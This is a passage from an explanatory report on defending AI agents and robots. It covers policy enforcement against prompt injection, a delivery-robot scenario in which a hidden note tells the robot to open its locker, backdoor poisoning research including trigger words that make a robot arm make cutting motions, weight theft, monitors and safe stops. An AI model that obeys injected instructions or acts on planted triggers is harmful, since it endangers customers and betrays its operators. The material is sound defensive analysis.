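The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single choice from a list of permitted values, the solution is for CoDA to set the probabilities of forbidden values to zero and scale up the rest in proportion. For example, an injected instruction might lead the model to give a stranger's address a probability of 90%, Alice's 6% and Bob's 4%. If the policy permits only Alice and Bob, their probabilities become 60% and 40%, and the stranger's becomes zero no matter how persuasive the injection was.

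With correct policies for each task, CoDA reduced the success rate of attacks to 0%, including attacks adapted to the defence. When a language model derived the policies from the user's request, the protection depended on how accurate those policies were. In the simplified example, an attacker might still get Alice's report sent to Bob, because Bob is on the permitted list.

One objection to these designs is that someone or something still has to write the policy and approve changes to it, and this will often be another language model. Xiang and colleagues accept the point. When a coding agent is fixing a bug, for example, nobody can know in advance which files it will need to read or change, so a rule written beforehand can't cover every case. They propose letting a model judge such cases but restricting what it sees. The judge would receive a short, structured description of the proposed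 change, without the web page that prompted it, and would answer one narrow question. This would give an attacker far less room to influence the answer, although the description may still contain a misleading name or value.

Only a person can settle some questions. If a manager asks an agent to summarise "all urgent emails", even a perfect model can't determine what this manager considers urgent. Xiang and colleagues add that a person or a company policy may also have to decide whether a coding agent should install a software package that looks relevant but could be malicious. But people are poor safeguards when an agent asks them too often. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the identity of AI agents, compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send log-in requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. Users who have to click "allow" all day stop reading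 what they are allowing. The post mentions one remedy, approved "flight plans", which let a person agree to a whole course of action at the start.

### Delegation, tokens and revocation

The policy enforcer controls what an agent may do inside its own system. Other companies' servers have no access to the enforcer's decisions. They can check only the credentials that arrive with a request, and those credentials often belong to a person.

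When an employee gives an agent their password, the agent impersonates them. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, describes a web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning. In the log, this looks like a legitimate export by the employee, because no entry records that a machine did it. With delegation, the request identifies both the employee and the agent. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, provides for this with a token, a small digital pass that has one field for the person who delegated the authority and another for the agent acting on it. A server can then apply stricter rules to agents, such as limiting them to one record at a time while letting employees export the full list.

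NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. It warns against long-lived access keys, because many of them work for anyone who holds a copy, and developers often leave them in configuration files and logs. A safer token follows the principle of least privilege. It expires soon, works at only one service and permits only the actions the task needs. A service can also require the sender to prove that they hold a secret key that never leaves their device, so a copied token is useless on its own.

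When an agent delegates a task to another agent, it should also pass on only the permissions that task requires. The delivery company's scheduling agent might be allowed to view every order in the city, but the agent it asks to plan one route needs only the orders on that route. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would pass such limits from one agent to the next.

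The company also needs a way to cancel an agent's authority when something goes wrong. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires. If tokens last ten minutes, an attacker has at most ten minutes after the company stops issuing new ones, but if they last a year, every service has to check an up-to-date list of cancelled tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to facts a server can verify, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. An agent whose software had changed would fail the next check.

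An injected agent would pass a check of its code and model, because both are unchanged and only the text it has read is hostile. Its token is also genuine. Identity and tokens therefore limit what a confused deputy can do and help investigators trace its actions afterwards, but they don't prevent hostile text from misleading it.

Official guidance on this is recent. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking industry how organisations should identify agents and which existing standards would need to change, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as part of the agency's work towards agent standards. Companies that manage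 their own agents can already use established protocols. Consumers are harder to protect, because a shop's website may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy.

### A message that asks the robot to open its locker

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying groceries in its locker. The customer's note contains a hidden sentence saying that a technician is waiting at the next corner and that the robot should open the locker there. The sentence could have come from a thief who took over the customer's account, or from a website that filled in the note automatically.

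In the simplest design, the planner reads the note and can call the "open" function at any time, using a credential that works for every robot in the fleet. Only the model's training prevents a theft. The planner is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense because it has authority over the lock that the note's writer lacks.

The company can rebuild the system along CaMeL's lines. One model plans the delivery from the order record alone. In this plan, the robot drives to the address, tells the customer it has arrived, waits for a one-time code and opens the locker. A second model, which controls nothing, reads the note and fills in a form whose only field is the drop-off point, which can be "front door", "side gate", "reception" or "none". The form therefore cannot pass on a request to open the locker at a corner. Someone who writes a hostile note can still influence which of the three places the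 robot goes to, but nothing else.

A small controller, separate from the planner, checks every request to open the lock. It requires a token naming the company's dispatch service as the delegator and this robot's planner as the agent. The token covers one opening for one order and expires after twenty minutes. The robot must also be within 10 metres of the delivery address, and the customer must have entered the one-time code. Neither the location nor the code is enough by itself, because an attacker could spoof the satellite signal, and a thief could trick a customer into reading out the code over the phone while the robot was still streets away.

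The same system has to deal with honest messages, including some that require a new plan.

| What the robot reads | What reaches the planner | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A note asking for delivery to the side gate | Drop-off point: side gate | The robot goes there and waits for the code |
| A note telling it to open the locker at the corner | Drop-off point: none | The robot goes to the front door, and the locker stays shut on the way |
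| A note asking it to deliver to the neighbour at number 14 | Proposed change of address | The server asks the customer to confirm in the app |
| A sign saying that the pavement is closed | Possible obstruction | The planner chooses another route, and the rules for the lock stay the same |

The note about the neighbour needs a second field on the form, for a proposed address. A fixed rule can't tell whether the request is genuine, because customers often ask for this and thieves might too. A model that saw only the two addresses and the value of the order could approve the change, but a wrong answer would send the groceries to a stranger. Asking the customer is safer, and the burden is small. If 1% of the fleet's 3,000 daily deliveries involve a change of address, thirty customers a day get one question each. Sending all thirty questions to a single operator who also handles every other alert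 from a hundred robots would risk the careless approvals that NIST warns about.

Confirmation in the app doesn't help if the thief controls the customer's account, because the thief can approve the new address and enter the code. The company could require a fresh log-in on a known phone before any change of address, but this would inconvenience honest customers who have just bought a new phone. A thief who also defeated the log-in could take that customer's groceries, but the token would not open any other robot's locker.

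A false sign about a closed pavement can still make the robot take a longer route. The company could compare the sign with the robot's camera images and with reports from other robots on the same street. It could also accept the delay, since a late delivery does much less harm than an open locker.

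## Poisoned training, hidden triggers and stolen models

The redesigned delivery robot keeps strangers' notes away from its planner, but the company still has to trust the planner's language model. Many robot makers take a model that another company trained, largely on text from the public web, and adapt it to their own tasks. An outsider who tampers with the training data or the model can influence the robot before its first delivery. Outsiders may also want to steal the model, and every robot on the street may carry a copy.

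### NIST's names for the attacks

NIST publishes a shared vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. It builds on the March 2025 edition of the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

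In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes examples that a model learns from. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by altering the weights in a file that other people download. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, such as an odd word at the end of a command. Adversarial examples are also unusual inputs, but they exploit errors that the model already makes rather than ones an attacker planted.

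Model extraction means rebuilding a private model, or a close imitation, from its answers to many queries. Weight theft means copying the file that stores the model's weights. The 2025 index lists model extraction but not weight theft, which is usually an ordinary break-in to steal an unusually valuable file.

The 2025 edition dealt with agents in less than a page. NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and defences against them. The draft also adds a separate index of attacks on agents. The 2025 index gave each attack a number (backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023) so that a supplier and a customer could be sure they meant the same attack. A robot maker could use the new index to list in a contract the agent attacks that a supplier has to test for.

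### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens.

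With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100 documents the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. At the standard amount of training for each size, the share was

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

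If the poisoned share of the training data had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest. One possible reason it didn't need that many is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was a nuisance but did not make the models obey harmful orders, reveal secrets or misuse tools. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The largest model tested was also small by current standards, so 250 documents may not be enough for a leading model today.

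Another experiment is closer to a robot maker's situation. The researchers fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by briefly training them further on a specific task. They mixed in examples that taught the models to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data for Llama grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker might find it easier to get a job with a contractor than to edit web pages.

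### A trigger in a robot's planner

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in planners for household robots. They copied a common arrangement in robotics, in which a large general model runs on a central server and each robot has a small add-on that adapts the model to its work. The add-on is a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that the software places in front of every command. The attacker can't tamper with the main model or the robot, but either supplies the training data for the add-on or trains it themselves.

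The team at Binghamton University trained add-ons for seven open models, each with two trigger words. When a trigger was present, between 97.3% and 100% of the intended malicious steps appeared in the robot's plan. This measure gives partial credit, so a plan in which the robot fetched a knife but didn't use it would still have counted as two steps out of three. Without a trigger, the harmful steps almost never appeared. In a household simulator, the poisoned planners completed ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones, so a buyer who tested only those tasks would not have detected the poisoning.

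The researchers also ran a compromised planner on a real robot arm. When a command to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. Patel points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (2026) that the same word would not necessarily affect an ordinary robot. The attacker needs access first to the add-on or its data and later to the commands. The first kind of access is plausible because many robotics companies may use models trained by a third party, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, notes in Van Wonderen's *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (2026).

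The second kind is harder to achieve against the redesigned delivery robot. Its planner receives only the drop-off point from the customer's note, so a trigger word elsewhere in the note would not reach it. The attacker would have to use a trigger that the form allows, such as the word "reception", or put one in the order record.

### What the defences miss

The delivery company can start by keeping provenance records, which list where each data set and model came from and who has changed it. If a supplier is compromised, the company can use the records to find which robots use that supplier's files. But the records won't help it detect that somebody edited a web page the day before a reputable company copied it, and a dishonest supplier can provide false records that look in order.

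Checking a model file's digital signature doesn't reveal a backdoor planted during training, because the backdoor is already in the file when the supplier signs it. The company also has to check every file that affects the planner. In the Binghamton attack the main model was clean, so a robot that checked only the main model's signature would have loaded the poisoned add-on.

Filtering removes suspicious documents before training. If a filter caught 90% of poisoned documents, 25 of the 250 in the joint experiment would remain, well below the 100 that proved too few to work. But an attacker who knew about the filter could plant 2,500, and 250 would get through. Long runs of random tokens are fairly easy to spot, but it would be much harder to detect a poisoned example that pairs a sensible command with a plausible, harmful plan.

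Trigger searches examine the finished model. Some look for a suspiciously strong link between a few words and one fixed output, and others try to reconstruct the trigger from what the model has memorised. Testing every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token triggers, which would take about 116 days to test at a thousand a second. Three-token triggers would take more than 30,000 years. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers weakens both kinds of search, but they did not run the search tools against their own attack.

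Their results do suggest that testers could look for a backdoor with little effort by adding random words to commands. In a model with ten carefully chosen triggers, other words still set off the malicious plan up to 2.5% of the time. At that rate, if the trials are independent, a tester who tried 100 commands would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one malicious plan. When the researchers picked the ten triggers by ordinary methods, the rate was as high as 71.6%, and a tester would probably have found the backdoor within minutes. The researchers did not report this rate for their two-trigger models, so the test may work less well on them.

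The company can also leave the model unchanged and check its plans. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same Binghamton group, uses a second, trusted language model as a judge. It first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. The judge then considers the actions one at a time, along with the earlier actions and an updated record of where everything is. This helps the judge catch harm that builds up over several steps. If a robot puts medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away, neither action looks dangerous by itself, but the record shows that the medicine is in the box.

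To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them, sometimes scattering the harmful steps among many harmless ones. They compared PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
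|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

PROTEA made these three judges worse. When they looked at one step at a time, they flagged harmless acts such as walking towards a bin. Three other models, which had caught 51% to 79% of harmful plans when they saw the whole plan, caught substantially more with PROTEA. Newer models would probably do better with either method. A company should test its own judge both ways before choosing.

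False alarms matter more in real use than in the test, because almost all real plans are harmless. If half the plans in the test were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it wrongly stopped about 7% of harmless plans when given each plan whole and 43% with PROTEA. A fleet that makes 3,000 trips a day would then have about 220 needless stops a day with whole plans and 1,280 with PROTEA.

All the judges did worst on cases where important items were lost, such as keys thrown in a bin. The harm depends on what the object means to its owner, which a list of actions doesn't show. The method also assumes that the judge has not been compromised, so the company should use different models from different suppliers for the planner and the judge. For the delivery robot's lid, the separate lock controller is a more reliable check than any judge because it requires the customer's code whether the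 planner's request comes from a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a mistake.

### Five levels of protection for weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without paying, remove its safeguards, or use it to practise attacks on the robots that run it. The usual reference for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. It defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. In a summary of the same title, Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

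| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
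| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

Moving up the levels mostly means keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access to them and making the file slow to copy out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it over a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the copy takes more than nine days, which gives security staff more time to notice.

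Laboratories' security commitments fall roughly in the middle of RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited outgoing traffic and required two people to approve access to weights. It aimed these measures at criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not at sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's level 3 includes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's levels directly and recommends up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

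It is harder to establish which level the laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that laboratories don't publicly state their level, and that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. Level 5 is still a plan, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), last updated in June, lists 43 controls and aims to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach Level 5.

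Even level 5 security would leave the techniques behind the laboratories' models exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them. A company can lock a model's weights in one place, but a technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Protecting a model that travels

A delivery robot can't keep its model in a guarded building. If it needs to plan without a network connection, it has to carry the weights, and a small model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each takes up only 4 gigabytes, which fits on any memory stick. Encrypting the file protects it in storage, but the robot has to decrypt the weights to use them. Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, tries to close this gap:

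1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its server.
2. The robot's chip sets aside a protected area, computes a fingerprint of the software inside it, and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. The server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there. An intruder who has taken over the robot's operating system sees only encrypted memory.

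This protects well against someone who breaks in over a network, but less well against someone who has the robot on a workbench. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected areas of current server processors by watching the traffic between processor and memory. The encryption turned the same data into the same scrambled pattern each time, which revealed information about the contents. Chip makers generally say that their guarantees don't cover such physical attacks. A data centre can use guards and cameras to protect its servers, but a robot on a pavement doesn't have that protection.

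Giving each robot its own key doesn't help much either, because the decrypted weights are the same in every robot and a thief needs to extract them only once. The company could put a small model that can drive and stop safely in the robot and keep the more valuable planner on the server, but the robots would then plan badly or wait wherever the signal is poor. Hardware protection also does nothing about poisoning, since it protects a model whether or not it has a backdoor.

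### Distillation

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from using it to build a competitor.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is standard, as they said, and not in itself illegal; the dispute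 is about whose model it is used on. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation is hard to classify as an intrusion, because a customer who pays for an account and asks a million questions has permission to receive each answer. The customer breaches the contract afterwards, by using the answers in a way they promised not to. The case for calling it an intrusion is stronger if the customer opened the accounts with false identities to get around a ban, because the company never agreed to serve that person. Distillation through stolen accounts is clearly an intrusion.

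The defences face the same difficulty. A company can limit how many questions each account may ask, but with a limit of 1,000 a day, a hundred accounts can still collect a million answers in ten days. It can look for accounts that ask similar questions in similar patterns, but a careful copier will vary them, and some honest customers, such as researchers running a benchmark, look much the same. It can hide the model's reasoning, which gives a copier less to learn from but also makes the answer harder for everyone else to check.

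## Limiting the damage of a successful attack

Any of the defences described so far can fail, so the delivery company also has to plan for an attacker who gets in. Isolation keeps an attacker who controls one part of the robot from reaching the rest. Detection alerts the company that an attack is under way. When the company no longer trusts the robot to continue, a safe stop brings it to the lowest-risk state it can reach, which engineers call the minimal risk condition for road vehicles. Detection and safe stop both depend on isolation, because an attacker who can reach every part of the robot can switch off its alarms and its brakes.

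### Memory separation and microkernels

The robot's main computer runs the camera software, the radio link, the planner and the program that controls the motors. If they all share the same memory, an attacker who exploits a bug in the camera software can overwrite the robot's speed limit. Memory separation prevents this. The processor keeps a table of the memory each program may use and checks it at every read and write. When a program tries to access any other memory, the processor interrupts it.

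The kernel, the core of the operating system, fills in those tables, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything. In Linux, millions of lines of code run with the kernel's privileges, including the drivers for cameras and Wi-Fi chips, and a mistake in any of them may let an attacker take over. A microkernel does only the work that needs full privileges, such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. The drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. One microkernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code. A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability for it, a kind of pass that the kernel controls and programs can't forge.

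Isolation doesn't stop a hijacked program from sending false data over the channels it is allowed to use. If the camera software is allowed to report obstacles to the motor controller, an attacker who hijacks that software can report obstacles that don't exist. The motor controller still has to check the data it receives.

### Two aircraft and a team of attackers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, engineers who built the software, describe it in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The engineers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry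 two pilots.

DARPA hired professional attackers, known as a red team, and gave them the source code and design documents. The team had six weeks for each main assessment. DARPA excluded physical attacks because it was most concerned about remote attacks that could hit many machines at once.

| Software under attack | Where the attackers started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Full access to both aircraft and their documents | They took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the Little Bird within an hour |
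| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The radio link | They found no way in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The radio link, and full control of the onboard Linux system | They destroyed the camera software but could not leave the Linux system or disturb the flight |
| Little Bird after phase 3 | An infected USB device, and camera software with hidden malicious code | Both attacks failed |

Between the first two assessments, the engineers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They also used formal verification to prove mathematically that the quadcopter discards any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually acts on every valid command that reaches it.

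The phase 2 test is the most relevant to a product like the delivery robot, which will always contain some unverified software. The engineers put seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground and divided it into two partitions. One held the verified communications code. The other ran Linux and an ordinary camera program, and the red team could install any software there. During one flight, the red team launched a full attack from inside the Linux partition, and the quadcopter kept flying without its camera software. On the Little Bird, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

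The red team's failure is strong evidence because its members had far more information than most attackers would. They could still have missed a flaw, since they had six weeks, while a government agency might spend years, and nobody in 2017 could attack with today's AI models. The programme also couldn't prevent jamming. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

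### What a security proof depends on

Results like these show that proved software cannot be hacked only if four premises hold: the specification includes everything that security requires, the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the proof covers the whole system, and the proof contains no mistakes. The last premise is the easiest to accept because a computer can check the proof line by line, while the other three are much less certain.

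A proof guarantees only what the specification states. Suppose the delivery company proves that the lid opens only after the customer enters a valid code, but forgets to require that the code be new. Software that accepts yesterday's code would still satisfy the specification. The HACMS engineers left one such gap on purpose. They assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that crashes the aircraft, so a thief with that user's identity could crash it too. Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy. Engineers can add requirements, and in phase 3 they added a verified geofence, which overrides any behaviour that would take the aircraft outside a set area. But a geofence needs an accurate position, and an attacker may be able to spoof the satellite signal.

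Hardware can also differ from the model of it used in a proof. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let a program infer the contents of memory it had no permission to read. The leak came partly through tiny differences in timing. A correct proof can fail to rule out such a leak if its model leaves out timing. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct.

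Few proofs cover a whole system. The Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that nobody had verified, and the engineers accepted this because the computer running seL4 stood between it and the outside world. They also had no proof for most of the tool that assembled the final software. Bugs can remain in such gaps, as they did in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, and those in CompCert were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. Every other compiler had errors of a kind that six processor-years of testing did not find in CompCert's verified core.

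Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the parts of a system that confine the rest, such as the kernel, and treating everything else as potentially hostile. This is a good reason to use verified software, but it does not mean the system cannot be hacked. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the verified code is free of whole classes of flaw, and an attacker has to find a false assumption instead of a coding mistake.

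AI has mainly reduced the work of writing proofs. Designing and programming seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more and about 480,000 lines of proof. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods. By late 2026, AI models could write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of research-level mathematics. The checking program verifies every step, so a company doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Reducing this work could make it practical to verify more components and to prove them again after every update.

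Writing specifications hasn't become easier to the same degree. A mathematician can often state a theorem in a few lines, whereas Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can state concisely what makes a microkernel correct. A model can draft the specification too, but if it leaves out the requirement that codes be new, it may then correctly prove the wrong property. People who understand the robot still have to decide what the proof should guarantee.

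### Alarms that are almost always false

A rule-based monitor raises an alarm when an event breaks a written rule, such as "the lid never opens while the wheels are turning". Such rules cause few false alarms but catch only the attacks that the rule writers foresaw. An anomaly-based monitor learns what is normal from past records and flags departures from it. If a car's wheel-speed message usually arrives a hundred times a second and suddenly arrives two hundred times, someone may be adding forged messages. An anomaly-based monitor can catch new attacks, but roadworks and worn tyres can also set it off. An attacker can avoid detection by staying within the normal range, for example by using forged satellite signals to shift a vehicle's estimated position slowly.

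Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and its monitor checks each one 240 times a day, or every six minutes. If the monitor wrongly raises an alarm in 0.01% of checks, the number of false alarms is

10,000 × 240 × 0.0001 = 240 a day

If a monitor raises 7,200 false alarms in a 30-day month and also detects that month's one real attack, only one alarm in 7,201 is real. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take 40 staff hours a day, almost all of it spent on false alarms. Staff would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking, including the real one.

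The company can raise the threshold for an alarm or require two different monitors to agree. The following figures assume one attack a month and monitors that each catch 90% of attacks at the original threshold. They also assume that raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to a tenth would lower the share caught to 70%.

| Arrangement | False alarms a month | Attacks caught | Alarms that are real |
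|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 7,200 | 90% | 0.012% |
| One monitor, stricter threshold | 720 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Two fully independent monitors that must agree | 0.7 | 81% | 53% |
| Two monitors, where one false alarm in a hundred sets off both | 72 | 81% | 1.1% |

Requiring both monitors to agree helps a lot if they fail independently, but they rarely do. A pothole can disturb both the wheel sensor and the camera. Even if only 1% of false alarms affect both monitors, nearly 99% of the alarms raised by both are false.

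Attacks on a whole fleet are easier to detect. The single monitor produces about ten false alarms an hour across the 10,000 machines. If these false alarms occur independently, more than 25 would occur in an hour by chance less than once a year, so a burst that large deserves attention. It could still have an innocent cause, such as a heatwave or a faulty update.

The number of false alarms a company can accept depends on what each one triggers. At 240 a day across the fleet, each machine averages one about every six weeks. Refusing remote commands until the operator logs in again causes little disruption, but if the machines are cars that pull off the motorway at every alarm, 240 needless stops a day would soon injure someone.

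AI developers have so much activity to monitor that people can't read most of it. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In guidance published that month, US agencies advised against relying on AI monitors alone. A firm limit on which servers an agent can reach works whether or not a monitor recognises an attack.

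### Where to stop, and on whose order

A pavement robot can usually stop and wait. For faster machines, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, so a stop button that cuts power to the motors, like the delivery company's, would be a bad design.

A driverless car needs a second, much simpler driving system that can take it to a safer place if an intruder gets into the main computer. This backup should be isolated from the main computer and have its own access to the sensors, steering and brakes. If the car's monitor detects an intruder at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared would stop the car in about ten seconds, but with traffic still coming up behind it. The hard shoulder would be safer, and an exit safer still, but reaching an exit 2 kilometres away at 80 km/h would take 90 seconds, and the backup would have to drive the car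 during that time. If the intruder has reached the backup as well, braking in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the least bad choice.

The danger was evident in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and that police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation continued. Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The Republic reports that one passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an emergency button and eventually got out alone.

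A self-driving car on a motorway should stop when its passenger asks, because the passenger may be ill or may have noticed a danger that the sensors missed. The car should choose where to stop, though. It should treat an order to stop from the operator or the police the same way, once it has authenticated the order. No order sent over a network should be able to make the car brake hard in a fast lane, even if its signature is valid.

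A drone over a crowd has no harmless way to stop in the air. If its motors cut out at 50 metres, it reaches the ground in about three seconds, at up to 110 km/h. It can hover until its battery runs low, or it can fly home or land nearby if it has reliable position data. A sensible plan is to mark empty landing sites before the flight, use cameras to confirm a site is still clear, and carry a parachute in case the motors fail. Spectators can't be allowed to stop the drone as they might stop a pavement robot. Only the pilot should be able to order a landing, and only someone who can see the ground below should be able to cut the motors.

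The HACMS engineers required their aircraft to begin a set routine whenever the radio link failed. An attacker with a jammer can therefore choose when the routine begins. If the routine always uses satellite positioning to fly the aircraft home, an attacker who can also spoof the satellite signal may be able to choose where the aircraft lands. The routine should therefore rely on a sensor that the same attacker can't easily deceive.

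The company has to decide whether the pavement robot should also stop when it loses its link. If the robot keeps driving until it receives a stop command, an attacker can block that command by blocking the link. The robot could instead need new permission every minute to keep driving, but then an attacker could halt it by blocking the link. The second design is better for a slow robot, which does little harm when halted as long as it finishes crossing the road first, but it would be a poor choice for a drone over a crowd.

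### A stalled fleet in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of traffic lights went dark. The effect on robotaxis was similar to what an attack on a stop function might cause, although nobody had attacked them. Cars run by Waymo, the city's main robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and cars waited in the road.

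Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more to the CPUC, a state regulator. The cars drove on after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them by hand after the rest. The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times. According to the SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

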